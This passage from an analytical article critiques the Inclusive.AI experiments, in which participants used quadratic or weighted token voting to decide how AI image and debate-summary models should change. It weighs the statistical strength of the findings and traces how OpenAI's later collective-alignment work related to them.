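| Global South, weighted, equal | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
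| Global South, weighted, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind US residents, quadratic, equal | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Blind US residents, quadratic, 20/80 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind US residents, weighted, equal | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind US residents, weighted, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Participants from the Global South gave the most tokens to tracking users' preferences in all four conditions. Blind participants preferred flags or tags in three conditions and tracking in the fourth. Few people in either group wanted to keep the model as it was.

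The voting method made some difference in the first round. People using quadratic voting gave "use more user information" about 11 percentage points less support than people using weighted voting. The test of the whole pattern gave a p-value of 0.022, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance. The second round, with blind participants, did not reproduce the finding (p = 0.37).

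Even the first result is fragile. When Sharma and colleagues also allowed for an interaction between the voting method and the token distribution, its p-value rose to 0.11. The shares in the first round also add up to only 84% to 93%, presumably because some people left tokens unspent. About half of the share that "use more user information" lost under quadratic voting did not go to any other option.

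The authors also write that the token distribution "significantly affects" the result among blind participants, but the p-value is 0.08. They add that it mattered mainly under weighted voting, where the share for flags or tags fell from 41% to 22%. But this compares two groups of 18 people, and the test for a combined effect of token distribution and voting method gave a p-value of 0.22.

A larger problem is that these tests do not measure the danger of concentrated power. The averages count everyone equally, however many tokens they held, so they show how people divided their tokens and not which option won. There is no obvious reason why someone with 16 times as many tokens should divide them differently, but large holders can outvote the others. In a 20/80 condition with about 25 people, five of them would hold 80% of the tokens. Sharma and colleagues state in the interim report that different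 voting arrangements produced different winners. With so few people deciding the result in the 20/80 conditions, that could easily be due to who happened to receive the tokens.

### Which arrangement felt fairest

On a seven-point scale, participants gave the process an average of 6.2 for being enjoyable or meaningful and 5.8 for being a trustworthy way to find the public consensus on stereotypes. About 81% agreed or strongly agreed that their contributions would be used appropriately in designing the model. Others had doubts, including a blind participant who suspected that developers might find it too much work to meet disabled people's needs.

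The team then compared the four arrangements using five-point scales. Many of the questions came from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that measures how democratic countries are. People who used quadratic voting rated their method 0.39 points fairer than weighted-voting users rated theirs (p = 0.037). But they rated the process 0.22 points lower on participatory democracy (p = 0.044) and 0.20 points lower on civil liberties (p = 0.022). They may also have rated it lower on judicial constraints on the executive, but that rating is hard to interpret because the hour-long vote about a picture involved no judges or executive.

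Sharma and colleagues most emphasized the combination of quadratic voting and equal tokens. People in this condition felt most heard. Quadratic voting's advantage in how heard people felt was 0.62 points larger when tokens were equal than when a few people held most of them (p = 0.003).

This result is slightly odd, because quadratic voting mainly limits large holders, and this condition had none. Participants may have enjoyed weighing the options, or they may have been praising the equal shares. One person called it among the fairest votes they had experienced because "no one had special influence", which is true of equal tokens under either voting method.

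The evidence for equal tokens is stronger. People who had them were much less worried that the distribution of power could lead to unexpected outcomes (0.97 points lower, p < 0.001), and they rated the process higher on electoral democracy. The preference for equal shares is the clearest result of the experiment, though not a very surprising one, since the alternative gave most of the power to a fifth of the voters.

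Some of the published numbers contradict the text. The authors write that equal tokens made the process seem more decisive and more orderly, but both coefficients are negative, which would mean the opposite. Their statement that quadratic voting seemed more orderly has the same problem. A reversed answer scale could explain the negative signs, but the authors also cite an average of 4.12 for decisiveness as a high rating. Other researchers could settle the matter using the data the authors have posted online.

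The number of comparisons is another weakness. The team analyzed 23 ratings, so for each factor it tested, about one rating would look significant by chance even if the factor had no effect. Sharma and colleagues do not report correcting for this. The equal-token findings with the smallest p-values would remain significant after a strict correction, but the finding that quadratic voting felt fairer would not.

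The experiment also could not show that the platform works better than a survey, although the team's case for it rests largely on the shortcomings of surveys, and Penn State presented it as an approach used "in place of traditional survey methods". Everyone used the platform, but testing the claim would have required a group that only answered a questionnaire and, ideally, another that voted without any discussion. In exit interviews, participants said that hearing others helped them understand the issue, but many said they voted according to their own preferences anyway. Without a record of their earlier preferences, nobody can tell how many changed their minds.

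### What participants said about stereotypes

Neither group objected to stereotypes outright. Several people from the Global South pointed out that nearly all nurses in their countries are women, so the picture looked accurate to them. An American participant made the same argument with a statistic (86% of nurses are women) but also wanted several pictures to choose from. A few people thought representation mattered more than statistical accuracy.

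Many participants asked for more control over the picture, such as a way to change parts of it. Others worried that an AI system that tailored pictures too closely to its users would show them less of other cultures or misuse their personal data. These worries apply to tracking users' preferences, the most popular option in the first round. The ballot could not show whether people had weighed the risks and accepted them, or whether the worried participants were a minority.

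Sharma and colleagues also found that participants from the Global South would accept a middle ground between varied and typical pictures, while those in the United States wanted the AI to be either accurate or open about its inaccuracy. Some participants from the Global South thought the nurse was standing too close to the CEO, which the authors treat as a social norm that the U.S. participants did not share.

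The paper describes these as differences between regions, but the American participants were also blind. Someone who cannot check a picture by looking at it has good reason to demand accuracy, wherever they live. They would also be less likely to notice how close two people are standing unless a description mentioned it. A group of sighted Americans or of blind people in the Global South could have helped separate the effects of region and blindness, but the experiment had neither group.

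### A second test, on a presidential debate

In the follow-up, *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues moved from pictures to political video. They first interviewed ten American journalists and media specialists, who helped them choose the material. They then showed 114 US residents GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. The participants discussed it with a chatbot and each other, and voted under the same four conditions as before. This time the ballot stayed open for 48 hours.

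The journalists found ChatGPT's summary factually accurate but lifeless. It left out the tone of the debate, the personal attacks and the candidates' lack of facts. Members of the public cared more about clarity and fact-checking, and one suggested marking false statements in red and true ones in green. The researchers conclude that experts emphasized emotion and narrative, while the public preferred facts and emotional neutrality.

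The vote only partly supports that contrast. "Provide more specific facts" came first in every condition, with 33% to 43% of the tokens on average. But an analysis of the speakers' emotions always came second, ahead of a feedback loop for users and keeping the model unchanged. Much like the journalists, some participants had complained that the summary missed how heated the argument was.

The order of the options was the same in all four conditions, so the voting method does not seem to have affected people's preferences much. The authors argue that early adopters influenced the outcome under the 20/80 distribution, because the gap between the emotion analysis and the feedback loop narrowed. But they rely on the same kind of average as in the first experiment, which cannot show the influence of large holders. They also write that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to vote for more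 facts and more likely to want a feedback loop, but neither difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.084 and p = 0.054).

Quadratic voting did not clearly do better here either. Averaged over nine questions about the voting, the combination that the team had favored after the first experiment, quadratic voting with equal tokens, got the lowest score:

| Condition | Average rating out of 5 |
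|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 3.93 |

The differences are small, and the authors report no test of whether they could be due to chance. People did worry less about unexpected outcomes if they had quadratic voting (p = 0.013) or equal tokens (p = 0.038), and the favored combination of the two had an additional effect (p = 0.002). Equal tokens also raised ratings of political equality by 0.81 points (p < 0.001). Across the two studies, the evidence for equal tokens is stronger than the evidence for quadratic voting.

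Sharma and colleagues nevertheless single out quadratic voting with equal tokens in their discussion. They write that quadratic voting gave "marginalized voices in our study" significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. The same sentence appears in the 2026 paper. Neither study had a condition with one vote per person, and the second did not recruit marginalized groups.

In both studies, people made scattered or brief comments when alone with the chatbot, but in groups they gave longer or more considered answers and disagreed more. The team suspects this is partly because chatbots tend to agree with their users. If so, a developer that asks for the public's views only through a chatbot may underestimate how much people disagree.

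### What OpenAI did with the findings

OpenAI summarized the result in one sentence when it reviewed the grant program on 16 January 2024. Inclusive.AI had found that people see a voting method as more democratic and fair if it shows how strongly people feel and ensures "everyone has an equal say".

The part about an equal say fits the data, but the part about strength of feeling does not follow from the experiment. Both voting methods recorded how strongly people felt, so the team could not compare them with a method that didn't. OpenAI also left out the lower ratings that quadratic voting received on some measures.

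In the same post, the company announced a new Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers. The team was to build a system for collecting the public's views and encoding them into the company's models. It was also to keep working with the grant recipients, including on pilots that would use their prototypes to steer models. These plans were a more definite commitment than the original call had made.

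Three months later, Teddy Lee of the Collective Alignment team told OpenAI's online forum that the company was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into how it develops and releases models. He did not say which ones, and the five projects he described in his presentation did not include Inclusive.AI. The Inclusive.AI team stayed in touch with the company and, in the political-video paper, thanked Lee and his colleague Tyna Eloundou for their feedback.

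OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) is the next public sign of the work. It announced a February revision that drew on feedback about the first version. OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future and was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules.

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a collective alignment study with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Each person read between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with people about 80% of the time. OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreement, and adopted some of them.

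This is the clearest case of public input changing OpenAI's rules, but the method has little in common with Inclusive.AI. Participants worked alone, without discussing the answers or voting on the changes. They also had to read English, which excluded many people in the Global South. In many ways the study resembled the surveys the Illinois team had wanted to improve on. OpenAI acknowledged that better methods would need more time for deliberation, but its post mentions neither Inclusive.AI nor the grant program.

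The company also wrote that it was investing in personalization, which resembles the option that participants from the Global South liked best. It did not connect the two, and it had other reasons to offer personalization, which makes its products more useful to each customer.

Neither OpenAI nor the team has reported that a result from Inclusive.AI changed a model. The project may have had some influence inside the company, since Lee did not name the prototypes OpenAI was using. But in the 2026 paper, more than two years after their participants voted on how to update DALL-E, Sharma and colleagues still describe the platform's use in a product like ChatGPT as a proposal.
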